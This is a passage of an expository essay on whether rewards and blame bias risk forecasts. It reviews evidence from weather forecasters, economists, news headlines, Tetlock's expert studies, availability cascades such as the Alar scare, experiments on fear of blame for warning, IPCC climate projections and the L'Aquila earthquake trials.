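The public Weather Service understated the chance of rain and the commercial Weather Channel overstated it, as one would expect if viewers' dislike of surprise rain influenced the company's forecasts. But part of the difference arose because the Weather Service does not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displays 10%, and the researchers treated every blank as 0%, which lowered its average. The Weather Channel also understated the chance of rain for days three to seven in both seasons, even though its viewers presumably disliked surprise rain on those days too.

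The company's summer excess for next-day forecasts fell from 6.4 points in the first study to 0.6 in the second. A lasting preference among viewers cannot easily explain this fall, although the second study covered many more places, which may account for part of it. An earlier paper, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), compared about a year of Oklahoma City forecasts from the Weather Service and the main local media and found that no source was clearly best. This also gives little support to a simple contrast between honest officials and crowd-pleasing broadcasters.

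The best evidence that The Weather Channel altered its forecasts to suit its audience is that it avoided giving a 50% chance of rain, which has nothing to do with pessimism. In the 2004–06 data, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues report that the company did this deliberately, because it thought viewers would take 50% as an admission that it did not know. But a 50% forecast would have been informative, because 50% was more than twice the usual frequency of rain.

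Some meteorologists defend deliberate overstatement. A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, states that forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing one would do serious damage, even if it causes many false alarms. Hoga and Lehmann disagree with this kind of reasoning, arguing that a cautious person can take precautions based on an accurate estimate, so nobody needs to inflate it to keep her safe. A 20% chance of a flood can be enough reason for a town to raise its levee, and inflating the forecast to 60% might lead the town to spend far more than the levee is worth.

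### Economists who stand out

Some employers of business economists gain more than others from press coverage. An independent consultant may win clients with one bold forecast that comes true, while an economist who plans production for a car maker gains little from a headline. Laster and colleagues used this difference to test their model, in which forecasters compete for publicity. They took twenty years of forecasts of American economic output from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of business economists, and measured how far each forecaster's predictions differed from the average forecast.

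The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. This alone is weak evidence of shading. Averaging cancels individual errors, so honest economists with different information would also be less accurate than the average, and those who trusted their own methods too much would keep departing from it. Stronger evidence is that the departures varied by industry as the model predicted, and were larger where pay depended more on publicity.

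That is still only a correlation. People who enjoy holding unusual opinions may choose jobs that reward them, in which case they would have made the same forecasts anywhere. Following economists who moved from one kind of employer to another would be a better test. The finding, like the model, concerns only how varied the forecasts are, so it gives no reason to think that publicity makes them gloomier.

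Other research offers explanations that don't involve publicity. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* attributes biased survey forecasts to forecasters losing more from errors in one direction than in the other. A retailer's economist, for instance, might forecast low because a shop loses less from too little stock than from too much. The usual tests for rational forecasting can hardly distinguish such a person from someone who reasons badly. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* found that individual forecasters' revisions are too large. The pattern also appeared among forecasters who do not call themselves professionals and presumably have less to gain from attention.

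Overreaction of this kind can make poor forecasters famous. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that a correct forecast of an extreme event may be a sign of bad judgment, because rash people make many more extreme forecasts than careful people do. Suppose 180 careful economists and 20 rash ones make forecasts every year, and that before a crash, 5% of the careful economists and 40% of the rash ones predict it. Nine careful and eight rash economists are then right, so the rash make up a tenth of the profession but nearly half of those who predicted the crash. If 40% of the rash economists also predict a crash in every quiet year, their full records will be far worse than the careful economists' records.

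Denrell and Fang supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts printed in *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The economists who had big successes by going against the majority were the worst forecasters over the long term. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, attributes this to forecasters overreacting to signals.

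The newspaper evidence is thin. A commentator on the investment blog Daily Speculations, who had worked on earlier studies of economic forecasting, objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and that the measure of success was unfamiliar. Three years contain few extreme outcomes, and a different three years might have favoured different economists. The general argument is stronger than this one test because the experiments and the model do not depend on that period.

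The extreme forecasters in Denrell and Fang's work may have believed their own forecasts. But an employer who promotes people for spectacular successes, without looking at their failures, will promote a disproportionate number of rash forecasters, and the public will hear more extreme forecasts even if nobody shades theirs.

### From rain to rare catastrophes

The Metaculus evidence that rewards affect forecasts is weakest at small probabilities, which are what forecasts of catastrophe usually involve. In Hoga and Lehmann's fitted lines, open-dated forecasts of 80% came true about nine percentage points less often than fixed-date forecasts of 80%. For forecasts of 10% the difference was about a third of a point, and below about 7% it vanished. However, a straight line may fit badly at its ends, and bias is harder to detect at small probabilities because a forecaster who inflates a 5% belief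 by a fifth reports only 6%.

Forecasters' small probabilities were too high whether or not the event's date was fixed. When they said 10%, the fitted lines imply that the event happened between 5% and 6% of the time. Because the error appears in both cases, the timing of rewards cannot explain it. Hoga and Lehmann describe it as a common tendency to lean toward 50%, which comes partly from aversion to risk. If experts on rare disasters have the same tendency, their estimates will be too high even if nobody rewards them for alarm.

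The incentive to overstate risk also grows with the forecast's horizon. Suppose an expert believes there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe, spread evenly over the forecast period, and values a score 5% less for each year she has to wait. Her best report is 5.1% for a one-year forecast and 19% for a fifty-year forecast, because she would be scored when a catastrophe happened but would have to wait all fifty years if none did. Hoga and Lehmann therefore expect long-range forecasts to be more biased. Their data can't confirm this, since few of their forecasts looked more than a year ahead and none looked more than about seven.

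Because she is impatient, the same expert also values a score fifty years away at about 8% of a score today, so even a mild dislike of misstating her beliefs might outweigh that reward. Few experts on distant dangers receive formal scores anyway. Their rewards are informal, and Hoga and Lehmann point out that a public intellectual whose forecast soon comes true gains a reputation for insight without anyone calculating a score. A forecast that nothing will happen for fifty years cannot earn its author that reputation during her career.

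Outcomes let outsiders find and measure bias and give forecasters a chance to correct it, but they do not remove it by themselves, as The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts show. If an expert gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.5%, about five will happen instead of the ten she predicted, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. A weather forecaster can collect a thousand outcomes in three years, but an expert who made one such forecast a year would need a thousand years. Contests such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophe, therefore have to use shorter-term questions to test accuracy.

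## Do audiences and news media reward alarming forecasts?

Experts on distant dangers seldom receive formal scores for their forecasts, so their rewards come mostly from the people who read, watch or hire them. Those rewards push risk forecasts upward only if audiences prefer alarm to calm. Psychologists have tested whether people think better of a source that mentions danger, and media researchers have measured how often people click on gloomy headlines. The results support part of what Simon suspected about the demand for bad news, but the evidence is weakest for fear, the emotion that matters most for forecasts of catastrophe.

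### Sounding competent

Boyer and Parren (2015), in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, ran five studies with Americans recruited online. In the first, participants read pairs of product descriptions supposedly written by two employees. Each pair gave the same information in slightly different words, except for one sentence. One description of a guided trek in the Amazon warned of leeches that could cause deep burns, while the other mentioned colourful birds and flowers. When asked which writer was more competent, 73% chose the one who mentioned leeches and 22% chose the other. For a computer program, 69% chose the writer who warned that it might damage the hard disk and 26% chose the other.

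The third pair was about a wildebeest stew that turned bitter if it simmered too long, and the split was only 56% to 41%. Boyer and Parren counted this as a clear result because they compared it with the one third expected if people chose at random among the two answers and "don't know". But hardly anyone chose "don't know", so one half is a fairer comparison, and by that standard a gap this size among 111 people could be chance.

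People tend to notice bad news of any kind, so the warnings might have impressed participants merely by being negative. To test this, the second study replaced the birds and flowers with something unpleasant but harmless, such as the poverty of the region. Participants still favored the writer who mentioned danger, by 71% to 25% for the trek, 73% to 24% for the program and 61% to 35% for the stew. A third study used new products and had mixed results. Participants favored a warning that a washing machine's fast spin could damage delicate fabrics over a complaint about its price, by 67% to 33%. But they favored a complaint about a seaside resort's remoteness over a warning that it locked its gates at midnight, and they split about evenly between two sentences about leaking and badly fastened diapers. Boyer and Parren had expected no difference for the resort and the diapers, because other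 participants had already rated the paired sentences as about equally dangerous. The effect does seem to depend on danger, though in the third study only the washing machine result supports this.

In the fifth study, participants again found the writer who mentioned danger more competent, but they also found that writer less pleasant. They saw no consistent difference in honesty.

The fourth study is the most relevant to experts. Participants read one description at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.4 from those who read a warning first and 5.5 from those who read a neutral description first. Warnings scored higher only when participants had already read a neutral description of the same product. An alarmed economist might therefore seem unusually competent on a panel of calm ones, but would gain nothing when interviewed alone. If the whole field raised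 its estimates together, no expert would gain an advantage over the others.

Warnings about leeches or a damaged hard disk are very different from forecasts of famine. Someone who knows which keys will damage a hard disk probably does know more about the program, so it may have been sensible for participants to infer this. None of the descriptions gave a probability, and participants never learned whether a warning was true. Boyer and Parren speculate that people rarely test warnings, which would let a false one keep benefiting its source. That is plausible for the hard disk, since a cautious user never presses the keys. It is less plausible for a forecast of famine by a certain year, which people can check when the year arrives, although how much false alarms hurt the people who raise them is a separate question. The same team ran all five studies and recruited participants through one website,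 so a replication by another team, using real forecasts instead of product descriptions, would be more informative than a sixth study of the same kind.

For her 1983 paper "Brilliant but Cruel", the psychologist Teresa Amabile edited book reviews from *The New York Times* into favourable and unfavourable versions, and participants judged the unfavourable reviewers to be smarter, according to Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023). An incentive to seem clever by criticising would help people who doubt a catastrophe as well as people who predict it, because a harsh reviewer can attack an alarming book as easily as a cheerful one. Admirers of the paper nevertheless often cite it as evidence that pessimism sounds clever. Critics who seem clever may not judge well, either. A chapter by Justin Berg in *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile* presents initial evidence that optimistic, benevolent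 judges may evaluate creative ideas more accurately.

### Attracting readers

News sites can measure what attracts readers much more precisely. Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, used to write several headlines for a story, show each visitor one at random and count the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 Upworthy trials from 2013 to 2015 and kept the 12,448 in which the headline varied. These included 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen about 205 million times. Because all the headlines in a trial led to the same story, differences in clicks reflected the wording and not the news.

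The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average headline got a click from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would bring in about 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views. That difference might matter to an editor with millions of visitors, though no individual reader would notice it. Upworthy also presented itself as a source of positive news, which makes it harder to attribute the result to an unusually pessimistic audience.

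Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, later reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned headlines at random. The probable cause was a server that stored one version of a page and showed it to everybody until the copy expired. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks. Its results, too, were nearly identical without the suspect tests. Both studies used the same archive, so their agreement shows that the analysis is sound, but not that readers elsewhere behave the same way.

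Before they saw the main data, Robertson and colleagues registered a prediction that words of fear, anger and sadness would all attract readers, but only sad words did. Increasing the share of sad words by one standard deviation raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase in fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%, and angry words had no clear effect.

This finding makes it hard to use the Upworthy study to explain forecasts of catastrophe. Sad stories are mostly about things that have already happened, while a forecast of disaster is meant to frighten. The dictionary is crude, since it would count a frightening word in a story about history the same way as one in a forecast, and the effect is small. Still, the best experiment on the subject does not support the idea that frightening headlines get more clicks.

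Fear may do more to get stories shared than to get them read. Robertson and colleagues point out that reading is private and sharing is public, and that earlier studies linked anger and fear to sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the result in its title and notes that such sharing would encourage journalists to produce more negative stories. But negative stories include reports of scandals, murders and lost football matches, which are not forecasts.

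The Upworthy trials also provide little evidence about how newspapers choose their experts, because an editor can add "awful" to a headline without changing the forecast in the article or calling a more pessimistic expert. To find out whether more pessimistic experts get more calls from journalists, researchers have to study the experts themselves.

### Becoming a famous expert

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert prediction, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question, which offered three outcomes, such as a governing party losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored the answers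 on calibration and on discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not.

Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts with the biggest media profiles tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Overall, the experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and they lost to simple formulas that projected recent trends forward. Students at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, though people who quote the study tend to leave this out.

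Tetlock's explanation is about how experts think and has little to do with pessimism. He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say. Foxes were more accurate, but hedgehogs gave simpler, more confident answers, which are easier to broadcast. Some hedgehogs thought the world was running out of everything, while others thought markets would find a substitute for anything. Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes a later book in which Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner say that optimism or pessimism did not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

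In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reports that extreme pessimists, his "doomsters", gave an average probability of 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Extreme optimists, his "boomsters", gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. The doomsters did slightly worse, but both groups greatly exaggerated the odds and, by Tetlock's account, the media rewarded both for it.

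He suggests at one point that alarm has an advantage. He asks the reader to imagine a television executive choosing between an expert who expects more of the same and one who grips viewers with talk of an Islamist coup and soaring oil prices. This is a reasonable guess about television, but he did not measure it. The example also shows why confidence and alarm are hard to separate. "There will be a coup" is a better story than either "there is a 5% chance of a coup" or "there will be no coup". Simplicity alone would favour the first and third statements equally, so if the first gets more airtime, something else must explain it.

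The link between fame and inaccuracy is a correlation. Producers may pick overconfident people, or being on television may make people overconfident. The study's setting slightly favours the first explanation, a selection effect. Collins notes that the experts were filling in a survey with no serious stakes and no risk of public shaming, so they had little reason to exaggerate their confidence. If the famous ones were overconfident even there, they probably believed what they said on air.

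Some hedgehogs defended their wrong forecasts by saying they had made "the right mistake", since it is better to be safe than sorry. In effect, they were claiming a weight above 1 in the Brier score. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such excuses, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes.

### How a fear spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) offered an explanation for how a whole society can come to fear the same thing at once, which clicks and fame don't explain. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people often hear about a danger, they think it more probable and so talk about it more, and then others hear about it too.

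Two motives keep the process going. The first is the wish to be right. Suppose one resident says that a nearby waste dump is dangerous. Her neighbour, who has no information of his own, believes her. A third person, who would have dismissed one worried resident, takes two seriously, and a fourth doubts that three people are all mistaken. By then the fear looks well supported, although it is based only on the first resident's claim.

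The second motive is the wish to be liked. A neighbour who doubts the story may keep quiet because doubt sounds callous when children might be ill. Dissent becomes harder as fewer people voice it, and eventually people stop doubting the story because they never hear anyone question it. Kuran and Sunstein call the whole process an availability cascade, and they call the activists, companies and officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

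In their theory, cascades can also lead to too little fear. If everyone around a person seems relaxed about a real danger, the same two motives will keep her relaxed too. But they argue that news outlets seeking large audiences generally emphasise danger over safety, which would tilt the process towards fear. Most of their article concerns the public and politicians, but nothing in the theory exempts scientists, who also live among other people and have reputations to protect.

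### The case of the apples

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance. Alar contains a little UDMH, which caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In early 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental campaign group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children. In February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. NRDC said it wanted people to hear the message so often, from so many outlets, that they could not avoid it.

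Schools and shops removed apples. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but demand for apples had collapsed by the time it announced this figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling it in the United States before the end of the year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, a sixtieth of NRDC's. Kuran and Sunstein argue that once the story was about children's lives, no official wanted to ask parents to wait for more research, so the public heard mostly from one side.

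The journalist Elliott Negin read the same events differently. In a 1996 article for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, he agreed that viewers had overreacted by mistaking a risk that builds up over years for an immediate one. But he pointed out that in late 1989 the EPA decided to ban Alar because of "unacceptable risks to public health". He added that later studies, including one by Uniroyal, supported the earlier findings in animals. Kuran and Sunstein, however, cite a United Nations panel that found Alar was not dangerous to people. Negin also emphasized that courts had dismissed a lawsuit by apple growers against CBS. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because the growers lost for failing to show that the broadcast was false, and no court ruled that it was true.

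The order of events also complicates the cascade story. NRDC's *All About Alar* says the EPA proposed a ban in 1984 and again in January 1989, and backed away both times. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary* says the agency ordered a phase-out on 1 February 1989. The council opposed the scare, and Negin lists Uniroyal among its funders, so organisations on opposite sides agree that the EPA had moved against Alar before the broadcast. The panic may have hastened a decision the EPA would have reached anyway, or it may have kept the agency from backing away a third time.

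Negin searched a news database for January 1995 to mid-July 1996 and found about eighty pieces that took a view on whether Alar had been risky. All but a handful treated the affair as a fuss about nothing, which he blamed on a public relations campaign by the food industry. One popular claim was that a child would have to eat as many as 800 apples a day for years to be harmed. The EPA called the idea that only a huge exposure posed any risk "nonsense". On this reading, a cascade of reassurance followed the cascade of alarm, and Kuran and Sunstein's own account of Alar was part of the second cascade.

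NRDC's figures imply that 20 to 26 million children ate treated apples. At the EPA's final estimate, that would mean roughly 80 to 100 cancers instead of thousands, so NRDC's forecast was far too high by the best official number. Its warning may still have been justified, because even a hundred cancers might be a good enough reason to give up Alar, which did little except make apples look better and stay on the tree longer. The writer Gregg Easterbrook took roughly this view in the Los Angeles Times (1994), where he and others also complained that the press had seldom compared Alar with other risks or explained why the estimates differed so much.

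Kuran and Sunstein say their argument doesn't depend on Alar or any other single case. That is a fair defence of the mechanism, but they chose their cases because they thought the fears had been excessive. Anyone who studies only exaggerated scares will conclude that alarm is always a mistake. This is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse, so the cases cannot show how often cascades exaggerate a danger and how often they draw attention to a real one.

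### Whether experts change their estimates

Researchers have measured some of the rewards for alarm. A source that mentions danger can seem more competent than a similar source that doesn't, and negative headlines get slightly more clicks. These studies did not measure whether such rewards lead experts to raise their estimates of a catastrophe. The closest evidence is an experiment that Progress Focused describes alongside Amabile's, in which people gave harsher ratings when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. It suggests that people adjust their judgments to impress others, but the participants were rating something in front of them, not forecasting a danger.

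The cascade cases offer mixed evidence on what officials and scientists do under pressure. After TWA flight 800, a passenger plane, crashed in 1996 and killed 230 people, there were signs that officials privately doubted that terrorists were responsible. Kuran and Sunstein say that officials pretended to take the idea seriously because denying it would have seemed callous. That looks like shading, although Kuran and Sunstein infer it from "indications" rather than the officials' own records.

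In their other cases, estimates withstood the pressure. The EPA's figure for Alar fell after the panic. In 1980, television news was covering Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, almost every day. The governor, who had promised to help the residents, appointed a panel to review the science, and it endorsed none of the reports of serious harm to health. Politicians still paid to move hundreds of families. In both episodes, the alarm changed what governments and companies did much more than it changed the experts' estimates.

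Experts can also inflate their own estimates without any audience. Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, while Quebec was debating independence. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into detailed scenarios, with particular election results, referendums and recessions, Collins reports that the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for the foxes, who were normally the better forecasters. Each scenario seemed plausible once it was spelled out. The exercise inflated peaceful outcomes too, but experts on catastrophe spend most of their time spelling out bad ones.

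## Are experts punished for warning?

When an expert warns of a danger that has a 5% chance of happening, nineteen times out of twenty it won't happen. Critics may then accuse her of frightening people and wasting their money. Experts who foresee this might keep quiet or lower their estimates, which would bias published estimates toward reassurance.

### The fear of blame

Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, examined whether people fear being blamed for warning about risks. They ran ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts who believed there was a 5% chance that a very dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could urge society to spend 10 billion dollars on a vaccine that would save millions of lives if the virus emerged but be wasted if it didn't. Half imagined warning under their own names and half anonymously.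 On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Even the named group leaned towards warning, since the midpoint of the scale is 4. The researchers told everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. That is generous to anonymous warnings, because an official would struggle to tell whether an unnamed person knew anything about viruses.

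The next study tested whether unlikely dangers are harder to warn about than likely ones. Each of its 539 participants imagined either a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people or one with a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was nearly the same. Participants then rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly. The average was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and worry about blame was also higher for the unlikely storm (4.39 against 3.65). But a storm that kills 100 million people sounds outlandish at any probability, so some of the embarrassment may come from the size of the claim. Among 381 Chinese participants, willingness to pay for anonymity was higher for both storms.

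Caviola and colleagues also recruited people who might one day have to give such a warning. They asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine publishing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. The officials had a stronger preference for anonymity when the threat was a 1% chance of losing 100 million dollars than when it was a 99% chance of losing one million, but the averages differed by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Five hundred AI researchers worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one (3.56 against 2.96), even though they were told that both were equally important to prepare for.

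Nearly all these measures concern hypothetical choices. Nobody lost a quarter of a month's income or published an article, and people may be braver or more timid in real life than in a questionnaire. The studies show that the fear exists and is stronger for unlikely dangers, but not how many real warnings it has prevented.

Participants were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only person warning and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence behind it. An astronomer who reports an approaching asteroid that other astronomers can also see is unlikely to be blamed, but an expert whose estimate depends on a long chain of argument is asking people to trust her judgment. Many forecasts of unprecedented catastrophe are speculative in this way.

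Caviola and colleagues simulated how warnings spread when experts differ in how worried they are or in how much they mind blame. The most worried or least timid speak first, which makes it easier for others to follow. A field could therefore go from near silence to loud alarm without its experts learning anything new about the danger. Although these experts were already worried, to outsiders this would look just like the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, in which people adopt a fear because others voice it.

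Experts' fear of being blamed for a false alarm has some basis. Study participants judged a decision to warn less justifiable if the danger didn't materialize than if it did. So did a sample of judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to assess what people could have known beforehand. However, *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* reports that people overestimate how much being wrong in public will hurt their reputation. Its evidence comes from scientific findings and everyday arguments, where a mistake doesn't waste billions of dollars, as a false alarm about a catastrophe can. Even if experts exaggerate the risk to their reputation, the fear can still keep them from warning.

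Caviola and colleagues propose anonymous warning systems as a remedy. An institution would publish an expert's estimate, arguments and evidence without her name, but would describe her expertise and perhaps the kind of organisation she works for. The support for this comes from hypothetical choices in the virus study, and the researchers say that institutions should test such systems before relying on them. Anonymity would deny fame to attention-seekers, but it would also protect experts who repeatedly raised careless alarms, unless the institution privately kept a record of their warnings. A simpler proposal is for institutions to ask experts routinely for every risk they can think of, including far-fetched ones, so that an expert who names one is merely answering a question.

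### Small numbers sound doubtful

An expert can also protect herself by saying how unlikely the danger is. In another of the ten studies, when a danger did not occur, participants trusted the person who had warned of it more, and blamed her less, if she had stated its probability. But stating a low probability can make her less convincing before anyone knows the outcome.

Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements about warming over the next 75 years. One gave a 5% chance of at least 6.3°F (3.5°C) and the other a 95% chance of at least 3.8°F (2.1°C). Both can come from the same forecast, so a reader who trusts one has no obvious reason to doubt the other. The policymakers still rated the 5% statement less credible, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was similar among 308 judges and lawyers, and larger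 among 201 doctors who rated estimates of a treatment's effect. Some participants saw versions with "or less" instead of "or more", so a dislike of frightening temperatures cannot explain the result. The researchers suggest that people treat the probability in a statement as the probability that the statement is true.

Wording can have a similar effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, advises its authors to call improbable outcomes "unlikely". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, in which people who read such terms perceived less agreement among scientists than people who read phrases like "a small probability".

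If listeners discount small probabilities, an expert who believes the risk is 5% has a reason to say nothing, but also a reason to say 20%. The same discounting could bias a timid expert toward reassurance and a determined one toward alarm.

### Climate scientists and the least drama

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed studies that compared the IPCC's climate projections with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than the models had simulated. Temperatures rose within the projected range, near the top. The panel's first report, however, had projected too much warming and sea level rise.

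Brysse and colleagues concluded that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists value restraint and dispassion so much that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They cite the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs as support. Many geologists resisted the idea of a giant meteorite partly because it was so spectacular, although no industry stood to lose if it was true.

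A projection that falls short of the outcome does not by itself show reassurance bias, because the evidence at the time may have supported it. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the climate may change in ways that make predictions lag behind, and that they examined only a small share of all climate projections. Some of the studies they reviewed used overlapping data, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

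Their best case is therefore one where they could question the forecasters. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, satellite and field observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. The forecasters could have used the models anyway, tried several rough methods, or presented their figure as a lower bound. Instead, they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at about its current rate, and noted that they had left out any rapid change. This gave a projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the forecasters said in interviews that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had, and they may be right. But journalists reported that the forecast had gone down, and readers who missed the caveat would have been falsely reassured.

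Some of the interviews suggest deliberate understatement. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Such a gap between private and public estimates would be evidence of understatement, but his remark is one man's impression of what a large group believed.

Brysse and colleagues also describe a backlash against scientists who issued a warning. In February 1992 NASA announced that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a government scientist at another agency compared the affair to Chicken Little. A NASA spokesman said the agency would not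 issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Scientists did attack the 2007 sea-level figures for that reason, though, so there is also some pressure against understating risks.

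One of those critics was the NASA climate scientist James Hansen. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he described how a lawyer for car manufacturers challenged him in court to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although several had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. He also recalled that the US Department of Energy withdrew promised funding after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels, and singled out the paper for criticism. He admitted he could not prove his colleagues were holding back.

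Their silence may have reflected disagreement. To show how fast the sea might rise, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre between 2005 and 2015 and that the amount would double every decade. Over nine decades, that adds up to about five metres. He conceded that he could not prove the doubling time. Glaciologists who had tried to work out an upper limit replied on the climate blog RealClimate (2008) that it was a mistake to present an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. Testing Hansen's scenario against observations will take a long time, because its first three decades would add only seven centimetres.

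Hansen's main example of a scientist who suffered for warning is the glaciologist John Mercer, who wrote in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative, and thought that the cautious scientists did better at getting research money. The science writer Philip Ball wrote in *When it's right to be reticent* (2007) that Mercer had suggested the sea might rise by more than five metres within fifty years, which would be by 2028. At the rate satellites had measured by 2009, 3.4 millimetres a year, it would rise 17 centimetres in fifty years. Mercer said only that the larger rise could happen, and even a small chance of it would have been worth a warning. West Antarctica has also begun to lose ice, as he feared. But critics who found his timescale alarmist had a point, and they may have earned their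 better reputations honestly.

In 1989 Hansen said confidently that human-caused warming had begun, and his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. Ball thought they were right to wait even though Hansen turned out to be correct, because the evidence then was too weak and he could as easily have been wrong. This is a good defence of caution about announcing discoveries, but it works less well for forecasts, which can report a probability below certainty. Participants at a conference in the late 1980s had such a probability but held it back. They told a reporter that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was "probably there", and that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say.

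### What the L'Aquila courts punished

In 2012, a court found experts guilty of negligently playing down the risk before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy, not of failing to predict it. Forecasters often cite the trial as proof that experts can go to prison for not predicting a disaster. Mackinnon (2014), a news agency reporter, wrote in his first sentence that the defendants had faced jail for failing to predict the earthquake, and reported the court's finding in his second.

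A series of small tremors preceded the earthquake, and Italy's Major Risks Commission met in the town six days before it to discuss them. According to the geoscience magazine Eos, prosecutors accused six scientists and engineers and Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring residents. They linked this to 29 of the more than 300 deaths. All seven received six-year sentences. Physics World reports that the trial judge, in his 943-page explanation of the verdict, wrote that the defendants had uncritically joined a "media operation".

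In November 2014 appeal judges cleared the six experts. The judges convicted De Bernardinis, who had played down the danger in public, over 13 of the deaths and acquitted him over the other 16, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. They cut his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

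So the only conviction to survive was for reassuring the public. Suppose that small tremors raise the chance of a large earthquake in the coming week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. An expert can correctly say that a large earthquake is unlikely, but an official who therefore tells people to relax misleads them, because the danger is fifty times its normal level and some of them might prefer to sleep elsewhere.

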